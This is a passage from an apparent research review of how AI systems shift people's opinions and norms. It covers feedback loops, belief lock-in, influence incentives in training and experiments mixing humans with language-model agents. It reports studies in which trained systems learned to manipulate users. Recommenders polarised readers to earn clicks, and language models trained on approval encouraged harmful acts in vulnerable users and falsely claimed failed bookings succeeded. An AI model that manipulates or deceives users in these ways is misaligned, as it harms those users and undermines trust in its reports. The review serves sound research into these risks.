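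This AI never learns from the group, but its effect still accumulates because people pass the altered opinions on. With a constant lean, the multiplier is b/(1 − b), as in the forum's equation, but b is now the weight people give to others. An AI that pulls messages toward a fixed point has a smaller effect, because the pull weakens as the group gets closer to that point. Suppose b = 0.8 and the AI moves every message a tenth of the way toward 0.90. For a group at 0.40, this at first adds 0.05 to the average message, as the forum assistant's tone did. The group's average then settles at 0.54, compared with 0.60 under a constant lean of 0.05.

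Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran a simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. They simulated the users' opinions and responses to one another, and estimated the effect of AI editing from edits Gemma actually made. When 60% of the simulated users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the AI's initial bias.

### Influence between people who never meet

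If a system predicted each person's opinion perfectly, it would only give her back the opinion she already held. Real systems lack data on many users and fill the gaps with data from others, which connects people who have no social tie. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* gives the example of a shopper who looks at five products on Amazon and buys a laptop. A stranger who views the same five products the next day will probably see a recommendation for that laptop.

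Wu and colleagues model this with a platform that observes only some people and predicts their mean opinion for everyone else. If a newcomer isn't observed and ignores her peers, her opinion settles at (1 − s) × her innate opinion + s × the observed mean, where s is the weight she gives the platform's prediction. If her innate opinion is 0.2, the observed mean is 0.6 and s = 0.5, she ends up at 0.4. If any observed member's innate opinion changes, the opinion she settles on changes too, even though the two have never spoken. A forum assistant that quotes the same figure to all newcomers creates this kind of link with every answer.

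A platform can also exploit these dynamics deliberately. Wu and colleagues consider a platform that always predicts the same value for one targeted person, whatever she says, and predicts everyone else accurately. Suppose that in each period ten people all talk to one another until their opinions settle, with a = 0.5 and innate opinions of 0. The platform always predicts 1 for one of them, whose susceptibility to the platform is 0.9. Another person ignores the platform.

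If the other eight people also ignore the platform, the person who ignores it still moves to 0.05 by talking to the target, and the group's mean rises to 0.09. If the eight have a susceptibility of 0.9, she moves to 0.14 and the mean rises to 0.27, even though the platform's predictions for those eight are perfectly accurate. (These figures come from solving the update rule directly. The formula in the paper's appendix has an extra term in its denominator and gives slightly higher values.) The accurate predictions carry the nudge from one period into the next, so an experiment that measured the nudge after a single period would underestimate its effect, just as a one-week trial underestimated the assistant's lean.

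Wu and colleagues tested how far their results extend in a simulation on data from Pokec, a social network. They took a connected set of 2,163 users and used a language model to extract each user's attitude to smoking from a free-text profile field. The simulated platform was given 80% of these opinions and predicted the rest with the mean, a linear regression or a small neural network. They also ran perfect prediction for comparison. Over 30 rounds of retraining, the variance of opinions fell nearly to zero under all four methods. In separate runs with the neural network, however, opinions sometimes diverged without a clear trend, so convergence isn't guaranteed for every kind of model.

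The result depends heavily on the assumption that people's average susceptibility is 0.9 to the platform and only 0.1 to peers. People in the simulation therefore take about nine tenths of their starting opinion from a prediction. Nobody measured these values on Pokec, and in the two-person table a susceptibility of 0.1 narrowed the gap by only about 0.01. The simulation shows that homogenisation doesn't require a regular network or perfect prediction, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is among real users.

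There is still little direct evidence from mixed groups of people and language models. In a preliminary experiment, *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) found that mixed networks seemed to converge faster than human-only networks, which kept the greatest diversity of opinion.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In Wu and colleagues' model, people hold opinions that can't be right or wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who are trying to learn a fact. On the forum, that fact could be the share of members who really object to shop links. The paper is about *lock-in*, a state in which contrary evidence no longer changes a dominant belief or norm.

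In every round, each user makes a noisy observation of the true value and updates her private estimate, which is the average of her own observations. She combines this estimate with what the AI tells her to form an aggregate belief. The AI forms its belief from the users' aggregate beliefs and its own observations. The users and the AI weight each belief by its confidence, defined as one divided by its variance.

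Users treat the AI as an independent source although it has learned from them. The first time a member hears the AI's summary, she learns from other people's observations. But she then reports a more confident belief, the AI treats her added confidence as new evidence, and the next summary is worded with more certainty. The group has now counted the same observations more than once. A member who knew what the summary contained could subtract the part she had already counted, but nobody in the model does.

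Whether the repeated counting dies out depends on how much each side discounts the other. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, so that there are N − 1 users. The AI multiplies each user's stated confidence by a trust level λ₁, and users multiply the AI's by λ₂. If every user has confidence c, the AI receives (N − 1)λ₁c in total, and each user then gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂c. Every round trip therefore multiplies old confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the threshold is

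(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Below the threshold, each echo is weaker than the last, and new observations eventually outweigh old evidence. Above it, confidence in old evidence grows exponentially while confidence from a user's own observations grows only linearly, so new observations count for less and less.

A belief can lock in even when trust is low. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 each way, the AI receives 100 × 0.1 = 10 units of confidence for every unit a user holds, and each user gets back 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit. At this threshold, users become overconfident but still reach the truth. With trust of 0.11 each way, each user gets back 1.21 units, and the belief locks in.

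The theorem should be read as a result about the aggregate belief, which with probability one settles on a value other than the truth when feedback is above the threshold. The proof in the appendix concerns the error in this belief, but the printed theorem refers to the private estimate instead, giving it zero probability of reaching the truth. That version is wrong because the private estimate is an average of independent observations, so by the law of large numbers it converges to the truth whatever the AI does.

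The group's final estimate may differ from the truth by very little. With 100 users and trust of 0.11 each way, solving the update gives a final error of about 3% of the typical error in a single observation. If one member's impression of the forum is usually off by 20 points, the group would settle roughly half a point from the truth. The more serious problem is that the group almost stops learning, because an observation from round 50 ends up with less than a hundredth of the weight of one from the first round. If the true share changed at round 50, the group's estimate would eventually reflect less than 1% of the change, even though every member's private observations showed it.

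Qiu and colleagues caution that the trust levels may fall as N rises, because people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows. A poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gave all its users together a fixed total trust of 5, then with λ₂ = 0.1 the factor would be 0.5, below the threshold of 1, for any number of users. The model also omits fact-checking and knowledge that the AI gets from elsewhere, both of which work against lock-in. It does extend to trust that varies between users and changes slowly, as long as the factor stays clearly above 1.

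### A simulation with language models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played users, and another played an authority that was presented as an expert but took its beliefs from the group. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, the users consulted the authority and revised their beliefs, and GPT-4.1 rated each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group's beliefs converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, two camps with a combined average near 0.5 became one group near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

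The instructions probably contributed to this result. They required the authority to choose one of the group's existing beliefs, and users to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words without calling the issue complex. A moderate position would have had little chance under those rules, although some users still hedged.

The models' own biases are another possible explanation. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues had networks of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents debate topics such as veganism and Bitcoin. The agents usually reached a consensus, but the position they agreed on depended little on their initial opinions. They drifted against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when a large majority started on the other side. DeGroot's model correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against only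 32% of the time, about as often as a random guess. The speed of convergence did fit the theory.

A group of language models can thus converge because they share a bias, even when no authority feeds their beliefs back to them. A control run in which the authority never saw the group's beliefs would help separate the effect of shared bias from that of feedback. Qiu and colleagues' simulation illustrates a loss of diversity, but the simulated users received no new evidence about the topics, so it doesn't test whether contrary evidence could still have changed the group's beliefs.

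### One consensus or several clusters

The two theories predict similar outcomes from different assumptions. In Wu and colleagues' model, people never give up their innate opinions, and they converge because the platform carries the effects of peer talk forward. In Qiu and colleagues' model, users never talk to one another, and their beliefs lock in because they have misplaced confidence in a shared source. In both models, the effect lasts only while the AI is in use. Without it, people in the first model return to the level of disagreement that remains after peer talk alone, and users in the second immediately fall back on their private estimates. Real users might recover more slowly, because they may not be able to separate what they observed themselves from what the AI told them.

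Falling disagreement is also ambiguous in the second model, because users still come to agree below the threshold as they all approach the truth. A researcher who saw opinions on the forum converge could not tell from that alone whether members had learned something or become locked into their beliefs. She would have to see how they responded to new evidence.

Both theories leave open whether personalised outputs would preserve disagreement. In Wu and colleagues' model, a platform with perfect prediction is already as personalised as possible, and people still converge if the network connects them. The outcome changes when members seldom talk across a divide. For example, suppose one pair of people starts with opinions of 0.1 and 0.3, and another pair starts with 0.7 and 0.9. In each round, each person gives a weight of 0.10 to their partner's opinion, 0.01 to the opinion of one person in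 the other pair, and the rest to their own starting opinion. After one round without a platform, the gap within each pair is 0.16, and the gap between the pairs' averages is 0.59.

With perfect prediction and s = 0.9, the gap within each pair falls to 0.06, but the pairs' averages stay 0.50 apart, so the pairs become two tight clusters. If the platform told everyone the overall mean, all four people would end up between 0.46 and 0.54. Separate clusters therefore form when the platform learns what to tell each part of the group from that part alone and people rarely talk to those in other parts. If the two pairs never talked to each other, the clusters would last however high s rose. With even a little contact, they would merge as s approached 1, though at s = 0.99 they would still be 0.20 apart.

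Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a language model only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their threshold suggests that the small ones need much more trust between users and assistant. An assistant with ten users reaches the threshold when trust is about 0.32 in each direction, compared with 0.1 for a hundred users. For one user with her own assistant, λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1, so at least one of them must give the other's confidence more than full weight. This is possible, since a personal assistant has few other people to learn from and its user may consider it better informed than she is.

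*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) models the loop between a recommender system and its users, and finds that personalisation can also shift individual opinions a great deal while the distribution across the population stays the same. Some users move up the scale as others move down. An anonymous yearly poll of the forum would miss this change, so a researcher would have to follow the same members over time to find it.

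## When does an agent gain by changing its users?

The forum assistant with the encouraging tone moved acceptance of shop links from 40% to 60% as a side effect of learning, and it gained nothing from the change. Its developer trained it to match recent data, and it could have matched a forum that stayed at 40% just as well.

Training can also give an agent an *influence incentive*, meaning that the agent scores better by changing its users than by leaving them as they are. This can happen even when the developer asks only for accurate predictions.

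### Making people easier to predict

Suppose the assistant forecasts whether members will accept shop links, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and its developer scores it by squared error. If a share p of members accept and the assistant gives the same forecast f for everyone, its average error is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures how wrong the assistant is about the share. The second remains even when the share is right, because the assistant applies one figure to both the members who accept and those who don't. This remaining error is 0.25 if members split evenly and 0.09 if 90% of them agree. An assistant that influences members can therefore cut its error by moving them toward agreement on either side.

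Ordinary retraining does not use this opportunity, but *performative risk minimisation*, the search for the performatively optimal model, does. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where people move part of the way toward a forecast, as the forum's members do. As with the biased coin, the best-scoring forecast is more extreme than the uninfluenced share, and when the feedback strength b is 0.5 or more, it is always 0% or 100%.

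In the forum, where b is 0.8, an assistant that has no lean and forecasts the uninfluenced share of 0.40 has an error of 0.24. If it forecasts 0 instead, acceptance and the error both fall to 0.08, even though the forecast is eight percentage points too low. The best-scoring assistant would therefore tell the forum that nobody accepts shop links when two in five members do. A small difference in the uninfluenced share can also lead to a large difference in the result. A share of 0.49 would end up at 0.10, and one of 0.51 at 0.90.

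With weaker feedback, the agent gains much less by changing its users. At b = 0.3, the best forecast is 0.325, which lowers acceptance only to 0.378 and reduces the error by less than 1%.

Ordinary retraining would have left the share at 0.40 in both cases. But when people move against a forecast, as drivers do with traffic reports, Tsoy and colleagues find that ordinary retraining shifts the long-run average further than performative risk minimisation does. A rewarded shift can also be beneficial. In their example of a drug trial, an exaggerated forecast helps patients by strengthening the placebo effect, but makes it harder to tell which drug works best.

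The formulas assume that the developer knows how people respond and that the response is linear. In simulations, learning algorithms that had to estimate the response reached nearly the same forecasts after some experimenting.

### Whether training picks up the incentive

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when an incentive does affect learning. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. Such a shift can be the system's purpose, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake. The paper calls an incentive for such a shift *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, and *revealed* if training leads the learner to act on it.

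The paper introduces two very simple tasks, called unit tests, to tell these cases apart. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The learner can thus accept a larger error now for a smaller one later.

The other task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds one point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect.

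With ordinary training, learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts every learner's training settings. In large populations, the learners then often gave up current score to improve their later conditions. The task and scoring were the same, and each learner still trained only on its immediate results, but the selection between learners had favoured those that made their own future easier.

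This happened even when selection was based on a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already collecting the extra point. A steady cooperator earns 0 per round and a steady defector earns −0.5, so the cooperator scores higher in any one round. The same correlation skewed the estimates of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. Although the researchers set it to ignore future rewards and used no population, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

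Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender trained only to predict clicks. Showing an article to a type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users were more likely to return if the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60%, they caused less, so perhaps only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive to change users.

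The researchers wrote these effects on users into the simulation, so it can't show how strongly a real recommender changes its readers. It does show that the training method can affect how much users change while the stated goal stays the same. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner gets the conditions another created, largely removed the problem in the unit tests but did not work well for the recommender.

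A forum company could have the same problem without using population-based training. Suppose it tries twenty versions of its assistant, each in a different forum, and keeps the version that predicts members best. The company may be choosing the version that has made its forum easiest to predict.

### Investing in a user

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of actions. An action that reduces reward now can still be worthwhile if it raises later rewards enough. A recommender can raise its later rewards by changing what the user likes.

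Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering*. They simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, and earns a reward for each click. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users range from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. This rule simplifies a 2018 finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

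The recommender saw only counts of what it had recommended and what the user had clicked, not anyone's opinions. Q-learning still settled on a three-stage strategy for partisan users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it found out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended articles from the opposite side, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half, it recommended articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often. It used the same strategy on partisan users it hadn't been trained on, but it couldn't polarise the centrist, so it just recommended centrist articles to that user.

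A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Suppose ten right-wing articles (a made-up number) are enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. The recommender loses about 3 clicks during those ten articles and gains 7 over the remaining twenty. With only fifteen articles in total, it would lose about 3 and gain less than 2.

Tampering apparently brought little extra reward in the simulation. A comparison policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had received the most clicks, got about as much reward as the tampering policy. Yet repeated training runs converged on tampering. A weak incentive may therefore be enough to determine what a system learns, at least when the learning method searches as thoroughly as this one. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning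 because it provably converges to the best policy. They did not test the neural-network versions that large platforms would need.

They also propose a test for tampering. A system exploits tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The test suits a recommender like theirs, but it would give false positives for a system that keeps retraining. Without that effect on users, the leaning forum assistant would estimate 0.40 instead of 0.60, even though it gains nothing from the difference. To establish an influence incentive, a researcher also has to show that the change in users improves the system's score.

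Nobody gave the recommender the goal of polarising people in the work described above. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) considers the deliberate case, in which the designer chooses rewards that encourage a particular shift in users' beliefs. The difference matters for oversight because an auditor could find a deliberate goal in the reward function, but would find only clicks in the reward function Kasirzadeh and Evans used.

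### When the person's own standard changes

Many developers want an agent to satisfy users by the users' own standards, not just by an outside measure such as clicks. Those standards can change too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

The *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over a number of steps called the *horizon*. A *Dynamic Reward MDP* adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she would score a step, such as her preferences, beliefs or mood. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the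 state of the world, so the designer has to decide which version of the person should score the steps.

One natural choice is to let the person score each step as she is at that moment, which gives the total

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the action and θₜ the person's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly use this *real-time reward*, because each click comes from the user in her current frame of mind.

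In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first showing at -100. That showing also turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The table gives the total score for showing them at every step, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The last column scores the same actions by Bob's original standard.

| Horizon | Scored by Bob as he is at each step | Scored by Bob as he was at the start |
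|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 0 | −200 |
| 3 steps | +100 | −300 |
| 10 steps | +800 | −1,000 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob gives the agent a net gain from the third step onward. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person gives a higher average reward per step than the agent could ever earn from the unchanged one, influence is optimal once the horizon is long enough, because any one-time loss of reward, however large, eventually becomes negligible.

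They define influence by comparing the person's changing standards with how those standards would have developed if the agent had done nothing. For a group, the corresponding baseline is its uninfluenced norm. We can't judge from the numbers whether the influence is wrong, because they would fit equally well if the AI had coaxed Bob into a sport that he dreaded at first and then loved.

An agent that is always scored by what the person wanted at the start, a remedy the last column of the table might suggest, can still gain by influencing him. It leaves Bob alone if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a believer, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning Bob's preferences from time to time may not help, because if the agent has kept him a believer, he will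 say that he wants more conspiracy theories.

The forum has a similar problem. Suppose the developer learns in the first month that members dislike shop links, and from then on trains the assistant to produce discussions those early members would have approved of. If professional joiners later sign up and opinion changes for ordinary reasons, the assistant will score better by steering members back to the old norm. Freezing the standard stops the agent from gaining by changing the norm it is scored against, but it can give the agent a reason to keep users' views from changing.

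An agent that judges outcomes by a user's initial preferences can also gain by changing those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that scores outcomes by his original ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him one, even though he now scores every step at −10. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each either rewards some unwanted influence or is so restrictive that the agent often can't do anything.

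### Language models trained on users' approval

Bob and the poet are thought experiments, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained real language models on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with another language model that played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model toward the approved replies and away from the others, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

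The conversations began from about 128,000 openings in four kinds of situation: therapy-like chats, travel and other bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the therapy-like chats, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

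In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users approve only of sound advice and left a small group susceptible. The susceptible users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while treating everyone else appropriately. It could do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

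These results are strong evidence that a model can learn through training to identify a vulnerable minority, but weaker evidence that training rewards changing people. The therapy-like chats lasted only one exchange, and the susceptible users already wanted encouragement, so the model gained by pleasing them as they were.

The advice conversations come closer to a true influence incentive. Users in these conversations were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then tended to rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. They also tested whether a model would target a minority of users, but only in the therapy-like chats. The experiments do not show a model learning to identify the users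 it would gain from changing, though Williams and colleagues think this is possible.

The other main limitation is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. That study involved real people, but the stakes were lower and the raters were not the models' users.

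The harmful behaviour was also hard to remove. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before each round of training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. This behaviour is harder to notice and closer to changing what users want.

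### Does a short horizon remove the incentive?

Many deployed systems choose each item for its immediate result, such as the chance of the next click, and aren't explicitly rewarded for giving up clicks today to get more next month. If influencing users means losing clicks at first and gaining them later, this is a good reason to doubt that such systems will learn to do it. Converting Bob, for example, produces no net gain within two steps. In the made-up calculation for the strong-left user, showing ten opposing articles produces a net gain only if at least nine more recommendations follow.

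Some influence benefits the agent immediately, however. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts more clicks now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon rules out slow forms of influence and leaves less time for early influence to benefit the agent. But it also makes the agent ignore delayed losses that would have discouraged it, so no single horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

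Whether an agent that makes predictions gains by influencing people depends largely on when the developer measures its accuracy. Tsoy and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, people react to a forecast before the developer scores it, so the agent can gain by influencing them within a single round. In the second, the developer scores the forecast on people who have not yet reacted. The honest forecast is then best for one round, and the agent has an incentive to influence people only if its score covers at least two rounds. For example, a forum assistant might tell members on Monday what share of them accept shop links, and its developer might check the figure against Friday's posts. The assistant then has an incentive to influence members despite its short horizon.

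Training may also effectively use a different horizon from the one the developer sets. Krueger and colleagues' learners were meant to optimise only for the current round, but selection between them favoured those that had prepared for the next. A company that compares several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best long-run results may select in a similar way, though how strongly this affects real products is an open question.

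Some companies have deployed systems trained for longer-term results. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite publications from 2018 and 2020 on Facebook's use of reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on a short-video service that trains its recommender to keep users coming back. These examples don't show how common such training is.

Williams and colleagues' results are only a partial answer to the objection. Their models learned harmful behaviour from conversations of one or two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent deception or flattery. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant further increase in harm. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not test this.

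In all these experiments, users respond to the system but not to one another. Members of a group also influence one another, which could change how much an agent gains by influencing them. In the opinion model by Wu and colleagues, a platform that pushed one susceptible person also shifted the opinions of people who ignored the platform entirely. An agent that scored well by winning over a few susceptible forum members could similarly change what everyone else expects, and its later ratings would partly reflect the norm it had helped create. The agent would gain more from its influence if the new norm suited it, and less if the other members noticed and objected.

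## How readily do people take up norms from AI agents?

The models so far rely on an assumption about how strongly people respond to an agent. Experiments can test this assumption, but different experiments measure different responses. A member who consults the forum's assistant might pick up its phrases, come to believe that shop links do no harm, or approve of the people who post them, and any of these changes might or might not last a year. Most of the experiments end after one session, so they provide much more evidence about phrases and opinions than about lasting norms.

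### A group names a shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how people and language models arrive at a shared convention. Twenty-four players all see the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, players are paired at random, and both partners describe the figure in one English sentence. They then see each other's sentence and a similarity score, which determines their pay. Players know that some partners may be AI agents, but not how many or which.

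The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can interpret images. The researchers varied the number of agents and measured *consensus strength*, the average similarity of all the players' descriptions in the last round. Identical sentences score 1.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Consensus strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
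| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

Consensus was 8.0% stronger with three agents than among people alone, but 23.1% weaker with eight and 14.5% weaker with twelve. It recovered with eighteen.

The groups with three and eighteen agents agreed about equally strongly, but on different descriptions. The group with three agents typically used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen listed triangles and squares. Another language model rated how much each description likened the figure to something in the real world, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with eighteen. In the groups with eight or more agents, people moved further toward the agents' original way of describing the figure than the agents moved toward theirs. With three agents, the agents seemed to move further than the people, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

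Chen and colleagues write that when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the final words. This percentage is based on who used each lasting word in the first few rounds after it appeared, adjusted for group size so that 50% means equal use per head. A figure of 60.7% means the average agent used these words roughly one and a half times as often as the average person.

The main weakness is that each row of the table describes a single group. The 127 participants across all eight conditions were just enough for one group per condition. The small p-values therefore reflect variation within groups, and can't show how much a second group of 24 would have differed from the first. The 8.0% gain with three agents is the least certain result, since two all-human groups might differ by as much. The switch from rabbits to triangles is much larger and harder to attribute to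 chance.

### Why the agents had so much influence

The agents were copies of one model, so they described the figure in similar ways before the first exchange, whereas people's first descriptions varied widely. People borrowed more from their partners in the first 20 rounds and became much more consistent in the second 20, while the agents' behaviour stayed comparatively steady. A person therefore read nearly the same description from each agent she met, but a different one from each human partner. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the agents would be stubborn members who all share one starting opinion.

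To find out whether the agents supplied ideas as well as words, the researchers grouped similar descriptions and scored the agents' contribution to each group as they had for words. When agents made up a third of the players, they scored only about 36% for ideas, below an equal share. When they made up three quarters, they scored 100%. The agents' vocabulary spread first, and people adopted the agents' way of seeing the figure only when there were more of them.

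The researchers then kept agents at a third of the players but changed their instructions. When told to imitate their partners, the agents had less influence on ideas relative to words (the ratio fell from 0.60 to 0.34), and consensus did not change significantly. When told to keep their own wording, the agents had far more influence on ideas (a ratio of 1.30), but consensus fell by a further 9.6%.

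A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, had less influence, and consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small model's failure to keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, which left people to converge among themselves. If they are right, a more consistent model will influence a group more even when the number of agents stays the same. An assistant that gives every forum member much the same answer is also consistent in this way. However, the evidence again comes from only one group per condition, and both models belong to the same family.

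### Following without approving

People in the group with eighteen agents converged on a description they didn't particularly like. In a questionnaire after the game, they agreed with the group's final description less than people in the group with three agents did.

Each person also reviewed nine of her own exchanges, guessed whether the partner was an AI, and rated how willing she would be to adopt that partner's description. On a five-point scale, people were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, after allowing for how similar the descriptions were. In the group with eighteen agents this reluctance reversed, but only six people were in that group. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to conformity, since people were also more willing to adopt descriptions close to the group's average, and agents dominate the average when they are the majority. This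 pressure to conform was higher at the highest share of agents than at the lowest, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The guesses also complicate the result because people made them after reading the descriptions. They may have disliked a dry, geometric style and then guessed that a machine wrote it. To separate the effect of the style from the effect of believing a machine wrote it, researchers would have to put different labels on the same sentence.

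A tangram description is a convention, and it lacks much of what makes a moral or social norm. Players expected others to use certain words, and the game rewarded them for matching, but nobody thought it was morally wrong to describe a shape differently. People probably give up a name for a shape more easily than a view about fairness or a rule that protects them. Most of these players were also probably writing in a second language, since Chen and colleagues recruited them at Chinese universities, and that may have made fluent wording more attractive.

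Even so, the result matters for an agent that learns norms from behaviour, because it would see a strong consensus in the players' sentences, although their ratings would show that many of them had gone along reluctantly.

### Learning a bias from an AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that tested whether people pick up a bias that an AI first learned from other people. In the first experiment, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

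The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad". It exaggerated the bias because the judgements were inconsistent. When it was trained on almost perfect labels with the same small bias, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When it was trained on random labels with that bias, it classified every set as "more sad", because the best guess is always the more common label if the faces don't help predict it. An agent that learns a norm from noisy evidence could exaggerate a narrow majority in the same way.

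Another 50 people judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. In a test beforehand, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last of six blocks, they gave "more sad" as their first answer 61.4% of the time. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's response to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just deferring to it. A comparison group that saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant change.

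Both the network's answers and its label contributed. The rate in the last block was 55.3% when the researchers presented the network as another person, and 54.6% when they presented people's answers as an AI's. The label had a particularly strong effect on whether people changed their answer when they disagreed with their partner. They did so about a third of the time if they believed the partner was an AI, whether or not it was. If they believed it was a person, they did so 17% of the time when it was really the network and 11% when it really was a person.

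This is the opposite of the reluctance in the tangram game. The face task has a correct answer, which people may expect a trained machine to know, whereas a tangram can look like many things. A question about what a group accepts is partly factual and partly a matter of opinion. Members may trust an AI's figure for how many of them accept a practice, but resent its opinion about whether the forum should allow it.

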